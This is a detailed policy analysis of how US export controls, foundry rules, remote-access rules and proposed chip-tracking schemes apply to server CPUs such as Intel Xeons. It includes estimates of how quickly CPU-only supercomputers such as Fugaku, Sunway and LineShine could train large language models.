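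The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough space for about 400 large racks. A Xeon's vector units are twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so a system built from Xeons reaches both limits at the same number of processors.

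| | 32 cores at 2.5 GHz | 128 cores at 2.0 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 64-bit speed per processor | 2.56 TFLOPS | 8.19 TFLOPS |
| Processors needed for 100 petaflops | 39,100 | 12,200 |
| Two-socket servers | 19,500 | 6,100 |
| Servers per rack, in 400 racks | 49 | 15 |

A 100-petaflop machine built with 128-core processors would easily fit within the definition's space limit. With 32-core processors, fitting would require 49 servers in each rack, but a rack of standard thin servers holds about 40. A machine built with mid-range Xeons could therefore exceed 100 petaflops and still fall outside the definition because it would take up too much room.

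The core count does not affect how much AI arithmetic such a machine could do. AMX performs 32 BF16 operations for every 64-bit operation on the vector units, so 100 petaflops in 64-bit corresponds to 3,200 petaflops in BF16, the peak of about 3,200 H100s. An operator could stay just below the supercomputer threshold and still have substantial AI capacity on paper.

It is also unclear when a room full of servers counts as one computing system. A machine built to run a single simulation across all its processors clearly qualifies, but a cloud company that rents the same servers to thousands of separate customers has a good argument that it doesn't operate a supercomputer.

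### Military buyers and blacklisted companies

Another rule restricts general-purpose microprocessors for military uses and military users in China and some other countries. It covers processors that perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second and can handle 32-bit numbers. Intel acknowledges that many of its processors meet these criteria. A single Xeon core at 2.5 GHz reaches 16 times that speed, so every server CPU is covered, with or without AMX.

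The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, often even the most ordinary ones. BIS has used it against CPU-based computing before. In 2015 it listed four Chinese supercomputing institutions, after the US government refused Intel a licence to supply Xeons for an upgrade of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. Those Xeons had no matrix engines and were far too slow to be covered by today's AI chip rules.

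In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended that change until 9 November 2026, according to a Federal Register notice. Without the extension, a listed company could buy CPUs through an unlisted subsidiary.

Controls on buyers work only if sellers know who the buyers are. Intel collects end-user certificates and end-use statements from its partners and customers. But server CPUs are sold in the millions, often through distributors and server makers, and a processor bought for a web company looks the same as one bought for a weapons laboratory.

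### CPUs made by outside factories

The January 2025 rule for chip factories may be the strictest control on CPUs, although it has little effect on Intel. BIS told factories to presume that logic chips fall under 3A090.a if they are made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes, or with non-planar transistors, and it made no exception for CPUs.

The older warning sign was of little use for CPUs because it depended partly on high-bandwidth memory, which very few CPUs have, as CSET pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips below the old cut-off of 50 billion transistors could also exceed the thresholds.

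The limit for overcoming the presumption is currently 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Factories may estimate the count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of the 7-nanometre generation, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres, and large server CPUs have considerably more silicon than that.

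A large CPU with no matrix engine can therefore fall under the presumption even if its TPP is well below 1,600. An American designer such as AMD can use a data sheet to overcome the presumption for its chips if BIS has approved the designer. Xeons that Intel makes in its own factories are largely unaffected, because BIS describes the factories concerned as manufacturers of chips designed by other companies.

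Chinese designers have a harder time if they want a Taiwanese or Korean factory to make their server CPUs. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China can't use the temporary "authorised designer" status, which lets other designers vouch for their chips before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved those designers. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for those designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026. The November 2026 rule then removed some of the remaining ways for factories to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a restricted country.

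The presumption applies only to factories and packaging companies, not to distributors selling finished processors. These rules can therefore be a bigger obstacle for a Chinese company that designs its own large CPU than for one that buys Xeons.

### What licensing would involve

If BIS announced that 3A090 covers CPUs, the effect on Intel would depend on which paragraph each chip fell under. Intel could sell chips in 3A090.b, such as the 8592+ at its all-core turbo, to China under licence exception NAC, but it would face paperwork and a wait, and BIS could stop a sale. Intel would need a full licence to sell the 6980P there, because that chip would fall under 3A090.a.

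Server makers would also be affected, because a general-purpose computer containing a 3A090 chip falls under 4A090. Most Xeon servers contain slower processors and would stay outside 4A090, but companies such as Lenovo and Dell would have to check which processor was in each machine before exporting it.

Licences for China became somewhat easier to get in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS aimed the change at GPUs such as Nvidia's H200. The 6980P is far below both limits, with a TPP of 6,711 at the assumed all-core turbo and bandwidth of about 845 gigabytes per second.

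The conditions would still be hard for Intel to meet. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any existing or new orders from American customers for use in the United States. Intel would have trouble certifying this because it couldn't meet demand for server CPUs in 2026. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

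An independent American laboratory must also check every shipment before export, although it may test a sample. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Intel packages many processors in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam, and those shipped directly from there to China would still face a presumption of denial.

BIS expected the policy to produce about 100 more licence applications a year. That number is plausible for a few expensive GPU models, and it suggests BIS wasn't planning to license CPUs, which companies buy in smaller lots and in many different models.

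### Overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid many of these restrictions by renting computers abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

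The new rule, in force since 19 November, partly closes this route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It mainly does this by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

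Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres count together if they share resources and balance work as a single network, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting its machines among buildings. The rule applies even if a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived, and the chips remain controlled when they are built into foreign-made equipment. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

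The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because chips sent there might be diverted. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) connects the rule's timing to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If 3A090 covers CPUs, Intel might need licences to sell the 6980P to local companies in all five countries.

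The data-centre control applies only to chips in 3A090 and 4A090 and to related items such as those in 5A992.z. If the 8592+ is in 3A090.b, about 3,900 of them would reach 12 million TPP. If CPUs are outside 3A090, or if the base clock is the right one to use, exporters could send any number of 8592+ chips to one data centre without needing a licence under this rule.

It isn't clear whether processors outside 3A090 count towards the TPP limit when a data centre has both GPUs and CPUs. If they do, an operator's ordinary CPUs could trigger a licence requirement for its GPUs. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s and 1,000 mid-range Xeons to Chinese customers. The GPUs alone provide about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the Xeons would bring the total to 12.4 million, which is above it.

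3A090 doesn't cover mid-range Xeons, so a Chinese company that isn't subject to the military or Entity List restrictions can rent them abroad in any quantity. That could change if Congress extends export controls to remote access in general. The House of Representatives has already approved a bill to do so.

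## Training language models on CPU supercomputers

Thousands of CPUs in one machine with a fast network can train a language model. In 2024 a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, which was trained on processors without a matrix engine. The training took about 3 × 10^22 operations, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than a leading model needs. The fastest CPU-only machine today is LineShine in Shenzhen, whose Arm processors have a matrix engine (SME). At the training speed researchers have measured there, LineShine could perform 10^25 operations in about 75 days, but nobody seems to have published a language model trained on it.

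### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

To process one token, the model uses each weight in one multiply-add, or two operations. Training then requires a backward pass through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This takes two more multiplications of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the changes to the weights. The total is three multiply-adds, or six operations, per weight per token. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, so it underestimates the compute for long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

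Fugaku-LLM has 13 billion parameters and learned from 380 billion tokens:

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion = 2.96 × 10^22

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but 10^25 to 10^26 operations is a reasonable estimate for the leading models of 2026. The two ends of that range match the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and the revoked US executive order, respectively. Training Fugaku-LLM took about 1/340 of the lower figure and 1/3,400 of the upper one. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their BF16 peak could repeat that training run in about 21 hours.

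### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku is a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, each containing one A64FX processor. Fujitsu developed this Arm CPU with RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku. The CPU has 48 compute cores, each with 512-bit vector units. According to *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment* (2021), it peaks at 13.5 TFLOPS in FP16, 6.8 in FP32 and 3.4 in FP64.

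The A64FX has far more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than a Xeon. *Supercomputer Fugaku* (Sato, 2021) reports a bandwidth of 1,024 gigabytes per second from 32 gigabytes of stacked memory in the processor package. That is nearly a third of an H100's bandwidth, although the H100 is 73 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes how seven universities, companies and institutes trained the model on 13,824 nodes. The nodes had a combined peak of 187,000 TFLOPS in FP16, about as much as 190 H100s or 2,300 of the 32-core Xeons in the central estimate of the installed base. The team cited the worldwide GPU shortage as one reason for using CPUs.

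Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient (the calculated change) and the running averages that the training method needs. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore needed about 208 gigabytes, so a single copy had to be spread over at least seven nodes.

The engineers ported Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training framework written for GPUs, and combined three ways of dividing the work. In Megatron-DeepSpeed, these are normally data parallelism, in which groups of nodes train copies of the model on different text; tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices between nodes; and pipeline parallelism, which gives each node some of the layers. The engineers also made the matrix-multiplication code six times as fast by rewriting it, and tripled the speed of communication over Fugaku's network, Tofu interconnect D.

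Tokyo Tech reports these gains but not an absolute training speed. Shirahata (2025), who worked on the project at Fujitsu, uses half the processor's FP32 peak, or 3.38 TFLOPS per node, as a planning figure for Fugaku. At that speed, the training run would have taken 7.3 days on 13,824 nodes. It could have taken much longer, because half of peak is a high target for training.

The use of FP32 in that estimate also points to a limitation of the A64FX, which doesn't support BF16. The chip does support FP16, but that format covers a much narrower range of values than BF16, which makes training less stable. FP32 avoids this problem but runs at half the chip's 16-bit speed.

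Fugaku-LLM was a usable model for its time. It averaged 5.5 out of ten on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, which tests answers to open-ended questions. This was the highest average among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data. It scored 9.18 on the humanities and social science tasks. The team trained the model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, and about 60 percent of the training text was Japanese.

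The run used only 8.7 percent of Fugaku. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggests that the whole machine could perhaps train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. The article seems to multiply the original run's parameters and tokens each by 11.5, the ratio of the whole machine to the part used. The number of operations depends on parameters times tokens, so the larger run would need 132 times as many, about 3.9 × 10^24. Even on every node, it would take 11.5 times as long as the original, or 85 days at Shirahata's planning speed.

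Later AI work on Fugaku has included much smaller models. *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (2025) used the machine to train transformers that describe how electrons behave in molecules. The main network has eight layers and represents each token with 64 numbers, which implies roughly 400,000 parameters.

### BaGuaLu and the 174-trillion-parameter model

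In 2022 a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on the new Sunway supercomputer. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machine has 102,400 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro processor that peaks at 55.3 TFLOPS in FP16. The processor has 390 cores in six groups, each with one management core and 64 small compute cores.

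BaGuaLu trained mixture-of-experts models. It copied the layers that all tokens share to every node and distributed the experts among the nodes. When the model assigned a token to an expert, the system sent the token's activations to the node holding that expert and then sent the result back. Each training step therefore required a huge exchange of data among nodes across the machine.

Sunway's network makes this exchange difficult. It connects nodes in groups of 256, but each group has only 48 links to the rest of the machine. If every node sends data outside its group at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth.

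The team ran BaGuaLu on about 96,000 nodes. With a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, it sustained just over one exaflop (a million TFLOPS) in a mix of number formats, about 19 percent of the nodes' FP16 peak. The team also reported that the system could train models with up to 174 trillion parameters.

The South China Morning Post reported that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, as many as the human brain has synapses. The team had shown that the machine could hold a model of that size and run training steps on it, but had not trained the model to completion.

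Whether the model fits in the machine depends mainly on memory. Dividing 174 trillion parameters among 96,000 nodes puts 1.8 billion on each node, which take up 29 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Adding experts hardly changes the number of operations per token.

Training a model to completion also requires enough text and machine time. Fugaku-LLM was trained on 29 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 174 trillion parameters would need about 5,000 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used. Mixture-of-experts models can use fewer tokens per parameter, but even one per parameter would require a very large dataset. There is no sign that anyone finished training a model of this size on Sunway or tested how well it performed.

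BaGuaLu's speed is better evidence than its parameter count of what the Sunway machine can do. If Sunway could sustain BaGuaLu's one exaflop while training a conventional model, it could repeat Fugaku-LLM's training in about eight hours and reach 10^25 operations in 116 days.

### LineShine

LineShine, the strongest CPU-only machine, entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in first place in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, on Linpack, the 64-bit test used for the ranking. No Chinese system had led the list since 2017, and no CPU-only system had ever exceeded two exaflops. The top ten machines were the same in the next edition, according to TOP500.

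Each of LineShine's LX2 processors has 32 gigabytes of fast stacked memory and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Each node has a network connection of 1.6 terabits per second, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

He also notes that the machine's makers don't say who manufactured the processor or with what process. Tom's Hardware attributes the design to Huawei. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) provides some support for this, since its software setup on LineShine includes KML, the mathematical library Huawei supplies for its Kunpeng processors.

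Lockwood's technical notes on supercomputers list the LX2's peak as 240 TFLOPS in BF16 and 960 TOPS in INT8. The chip has 304 cores at 1.55 GHz, so each core performs about 2,040 INT8 operations per cycle, practically the same as an AMX core. In BF16, each core performs half as many operations per cycle as an AMX core. The whole machine has a BF16 peak of 10.9 exaflops, equal to that of 11,000 H100s or 133,000 of the 32-core Xeons.

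LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during the Linpack test. An H100 cluster with the same peak BF16 performance would need about 14 megawatts, assuming that 20,000 H100s need a little over 25 megawatts.

The best evidence on training comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*. They trained a 6.3-billion-parameter transformer to reconstruct satellite images from heavily compressed data, which relies on the same kind of large matrix multiplications as a language model. Training sustained 1.54 exaflops in BF16 on 20,480 nodes, or 40,960 processors. That is 15.7 percent of the theoretical peak, and about what 3,900 H100s would deliver at 40 percent of their peak.

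Zhang and colleagues ran only 20 training steps for each setup and averaged the time of the last ten. Each step processed 252 million tokens. By the formula, that is 9.5 × 10^18 operations, which take roughly six seconds at the measured speed. The timed run on the full machine therefore lasted about two minutes. A real training run takes weeks, and the operator has to save its progress regularly and restart it after hardware failures.

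The researchers trained for somewhat longer to compare the full machine with four nodes. Starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached a given error level in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. These step counts overstate the full machine's advantage because the researchers increased the amount of data per step in proportion to the number of nodes. One step on the full machine covered as much data as 5,120 steps on four nodes, so the smaller run had seen only about a fiftieth as much data.

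The table shows how long each machine would need at the best available estimate of its training speed. None of these speeds comes from a long run with a large language model, so the times are optimistic.

| Machine and sustained speed | 3 × 10^22 operations (Fugaku-LLM) | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Fugaku, 0.54 exaflops (planning figure) | 15 hours | 215 days | 5.9 years |
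| Sunway with BaGuaLu, 1 exaflop | 8 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| LineShine, 1.54 exaflops | 5 hours | 75 days | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak, 4 exaflops | 2 hours | 29 days | 293 days |

On these figures, a state that dedicated its largest CPU supercomputer to AI for a few months could train a model above the EU's threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would take even LineShine two years.

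There is no public sign that LineShine's operators are trying to train a language model on it. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* lists scientific AI and large-model inference among the machine's uses, along with weather, engineering and drug research. Other teams have trained scientific models on it, including billion-parameter models that predict the forces between atoms. A national centre might not announce that it was training a language model, but the training would keep many scientific users off the machine for months.

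### What slows these machines down

LineShine loses most of its speed inside the node. Zhang and colleagues found that the full machine of 20,480 nodes ran at 76 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from a single node would give. The full machine reached 15.7 percent of peak, so a single node must have reached about 21 percent. Nearly four-fifths of peak speed was therefore lost within the node, and the network and coordination between nodes reduced the remaining speed by about a quarter.

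Software explains much of this. The researchers started with the vendor's own mathematical library, with which one training step took 51.3 seconds on a single node. Their changes cut this to 5.0 seconds:

| Change | Time per step afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Placing data in the fast memory | 26.3 seconds | 1.9 times |
| New code for the matrix and vector units | 7.7 seconds | 3.4 times |
| Faster communication | 6.1 seconds | 1.3 times |
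| Less overhead from the AI framework | 5.0 seconds | 1.2 times |

Before these changes, the node ran at about 2 percent of its peak. According to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier project that trained a small cosmology model on 16,384 of Fugaku's processors also reached about 2 percent. Two large language-model runs on Nvidia GPUs in the same comparison reached 52 and 55 percent, but one on 6,144 H100s reached only 23 percent.

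A great many engineers have spent years improving GPU software. When the LineShine team trained with PyTorch, the software spent 24 percent of the running time on tasks such as allocating memory and deciding which operation to start next. On a GPU system, a host CPU can prepare the next operations while the GPU calculates. The team got a similar effect by moving this work to a separate thread, which reduced the overhead to 2 percent.

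Memory is the other problem inside the node. The LX2's cores form eight clusters, each with only 4 gigabytes of fast memory and 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A cluster can read its own fast memory at 450 gigabytes per second, but the speed falls to 170 when the data is on the processor's other die and to 45 when it is on the node's other processor. Programmers therefore have to decide where to keep every large block of data and when to move it.

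Larger models would make this harder. Even the satellite-image model, with 8 billion parameters, ran out of memory until the researchers improved the memory management. The 16-bit weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, about four times the memory of one cluster. Several clusters would have to split each copy of the model between them and exchange data within every training step. The language models that most interest governments may therefore train at less than the measured 1.54 exaflops.

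The network matters more than its share of LineShine's losses suggests, because LineShine's network is exceptionally fast. After each step, nodes that have trained on different data must combine their gradients. For a model with 6.3 billion parameters, each node has to send about 25 gigabytes if the gradients are in a 16-bit format. This takes an eighth of a second at 1.6 terabits per second. It would take eight seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed of many ordinary servers' connections, which is longer than the rest of the step. A company with 20,000 ordinary Xeon servers could not simply connect them and expect comparable results, even if their processors had the same peak speed.

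The processors also devote much of their design to 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need and AI doesn't. The A64FX, the SW26010-Pro and the LX2 are only about four times as fast in 16-bit formats as in 64-bit. According to TOP500, LineShine ran a version of Linpack that allows shorter numbers 3.6 times as fast as the standard version, while El Capitan, an American machine with GPUs, ran it 9.2 times as fast and took first place. LineShine came close to the maximum its hardware allows, so better software would not help much here. Xeons with AMX are better suited to AI in this respect, because their BF16 peaks are 32 times their 64-bit peaks.

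### Whether these are general-purpose CPUs

The A64FX is clearly a CPU. Fujitsu calls it one in *Supercomputer Fugaku CPU A64FX* (2020). Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that operates Fugaku, points out in *Towards FugakuNEXT* (2022) that it runs the same programs as smartphones. Fujitsu chose the Arm instruction set partly so that more people would use the machine.

The SW26010-Pro is harder to classify, and a regulator could reasonably call it either a CPU or an AI accelerator. Like a CPU, it runs without a separate host processor. However, 384 of its 390 cores are small compute cores with their own local memory, and programmers have to write code specifically for them using Sunway's own tools. In practice, it resembles a few ordinary cores and a large accelerator on the same chip.

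The LX2 falls between the two. All its cores are Arm cores that can run an operating system, and it supports standard tools such as PyTorch. But it draws 690 watts and has stacked memory and a large SME unit in every core, so a company would not buy it to host websites. It shows that designers can give a chip as much capacity for matrix arithmetic as an accelerator and still call it a CPU.

The distinction matters if ECCN 3A090 excludes CPUs. If it covers them, only the LX2 scores high enough to fall under it.

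| | A64FX | SW26010-Pro | LX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in 16-bit formats | 13.5 TFLOPS | 55.3 TFLOPS | 240 TFLOPS |
| TPP of one processor | 216 | 885 | 7,680 |
| Processors in the machine | 158,976 | 102,400 | 45,360 |
| TPP of the whole machine | 34 million | 91 million | 348 million |
| H100-equivalents by 16-bit arithmetic | 2,200 | 5,700 | 11,000 |

An A64FX has a TPP less than a seventh of the lowest threshold in 3A090, and its 400-square-millimetre die gives it a performance density of 0.54. A rule applied to each chip separately would therefore not cover a shipment of 13,824 of them, the number used to train Fugaku-LLM. Their combined TPP of 3 million is also below the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres begins to apply. The supercomputer end-use rule, however, applies to the performance of the whole system, and all three machines are far above its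 limit.

The LX2 exceeds the 4,800 threshold only because of its INT8 speed. In BF16, the format Zhang and colleagues used for training, it scores 3,840. BIS counts the highest score, so the chip would fall under 3A090.a. That classification would matter if a factory outside China made the chip, since American rules restrict what such factories can produce for Chinese designers. If a Chinese factory made it, a chip export threshold would not have stopped LineShine, however low it was set.

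## Chip tracking and built-in controls, and why CPUs fall outside them

The tracking schemes that governments and companies have built or proposed for AI chips leave out ordinary server CPUs, and the leading bill in the US Congress excludes CPUs by name. Policymakers designed these schemes to catch GPUs smuggled to China, but most Xeons can go to China legally, so locating one would seldom reveal a violation. Recent Xeons have security functions that could support some monitoring, but a regulator would have to track tens of millions of processors, most of them doing ordinary work.

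Chip tracking is meant to address a weakness in export licensing, which applies mainly when a chip is sold or shipped. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls depend on regulators being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop restricted buyers from combining many slower chips. The controls don't give regulators any of these abilities. Combining slower chips is the concern most relevant to CPUs.

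### How the proposals work

A chip registry is a list of serial numbers with the owner and location of each chip. The maker enters a chip when it sells it, and later owners report resales, moves and disposal. Someone has to check these reports against the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's existing records show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer, but not how many the customer still has. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme in which non-working replicas took the place of servers already sent to China.

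Location verification uses the travel time of a signal. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the round trip sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

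distance in kilometres ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 400 kilometres of the landmark. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, so the chip is usually closer. A late reply doesn't prove the chip has moved, because a slow connection has the same effect. Placing a chip within 20 miles (32 kilometres) requires an unexplained delay of less than about a third of a millisecond, and therefore a nearby landmark.

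Remote attestation lets someone verify from a distance what software a chip is running. As the software loads, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs the hash with its private key. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of an approved program. A regulator could use this to confirm that nobody has altered a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

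With usage reporting, the chip or its server would count operations or busy hours and send the totals to the maker or a regulator. The totals could reveal a large training run without exposing the model or its data. They are trustworthy only if the owner can't alter them, so usage reporting normally depends on attestation.

Offline licensing is the most intrusive proposal. The regulator issues a digitally signed licence for one chip, valid for a set time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. RAND, a research organisation, examined this idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), along with a design that would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips.

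*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the general case for such functions. It argues that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the necessary security features, though these would need strengthening against a well-funded owner determined to defeat them. The proposal concerns data-centre AI chips. RAND's paper sets its scope by export category and looks for ways to exempt chips that would otherwise fall under 3A090 and 4A090.

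### What is in use and what is close to becoming law

Nvidia has the largest working chip-tracking system. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether a GPU is where it should be, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

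Even if each of those GPUs equalled three H100s, together they would make up less than 1 percent of the world's estimated stock of AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and that, according to CSET, such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. It doesn't seem to require timed location checks from anyone. Avellar and Grunewald classify these checks as a method that export enforcement doesn't yet use, but rate their potential effectiveness as high.

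The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. The Act was close to becoming law in early December, but leaders had not released the final text.

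Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, to the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent abroad. Commerce could choose on-site audits, signed statements from a trusted operator, timed location checks or another method, and vary the method by country and customer. Commerce could also keep a registry of covered chips, with the location and current user of each.

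Huizenga's text also gives Commerce no mandate to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Because offline licensing is meant to stop a chip from working, the Act wouldn't require it either. The requirements also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States.

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too weak or too demanding. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits are only "periodic", which gives owners time to prepare, and that the deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms instead of a year. Enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The committee version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail verification,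 but under Huizenga's June text the rule "may" include one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia staff told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account more believable.

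### The exclusion for CPUs

Huizenga's text covers products in export categories 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related ".z" entries, along with "substantially similar items", but only if companies design or market them for data centres. It excludes microprocessors "such as central processing units, that are not graphics processing units or similar products". This should exempt server Xeons, even though Intel sells them for data centres.

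The duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", but the exclusion modifies a slightly different term, "covered integrated circuit". This small drafting problem leaves some doubt about whether CPUs are excluded, but the intention to leave them out is clear, and a court or agency would probably follow it.

The exclusion is also weak evidence that 3A090 itself covers CPUs, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to exclude them here. The evidence is weak because legislators often add exclusions to remove doubt. If 3A090 does cover CPUs, the exclusion would have an odd result, because Intel might need a full licence to sell the 128-core Xeon 6980P to China, but nobody would have to track a 6980P exported to any other country.

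Earlier versions relied more on export categories. The original Senate bill, published by GovInfo, defined covered chips by categories 3A090 and 3A001.z. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion measure that would block sales of the most powerful GPUs to China, takes its performance measures from 3A090. The text published by Punchbowl News includes an exclusion that ends with the same words about graphics processors.

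| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What sets its scope | Server CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June text | Close to passing, not yet law | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, for data-centre products | Excluded by name |
| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | In use; requirement for neoclouds announced | Product type: Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Not covered |
| BIS inventory reports | In force for approved data centres | Chips shipped under the approval | Probably only if 3A090 covers them |
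| Offline licensing, in RAND's paper | Proposal | 3A090 and 4A090 | Only if 3A090 covers them |

Tracking can still cover some CPUs indirectly, because locating a GPU also locates the CPU in the same server. However, few AMX processors share a server with GPUs.

### What covering CPUs would take

Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that would include CPUs and add many more devices to track. About 30 million AMX processors are in service, roughly 300 times the number of GPUs in Nvidia's system. A regulator would have to track 12 mid-range Xeons to account for as much peak arithmetic as one H100.

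Checking 30 million processors once a day means about 350 checks per second, which a few servers could handle. Following up failures would take far more work. If one processor in a thousand failed to answer because of a network fault, a firewall or an unreported disposal, there would be 30,000 cases to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million requested for 2027, and they favour methods that exporters and private auditors can carry out.

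A regulator could reduce the burden by tracking only the largest CPUs. Suppose that nine in ten processors have 24 cores and the rest have 128. Tracking only the 128-core model would cut the number of tracked devices by 90 percent and still cover 37 percent of the cores. This would use limited staff much better than tracking every Xeon, but would leave most of the capacity unmonitored.

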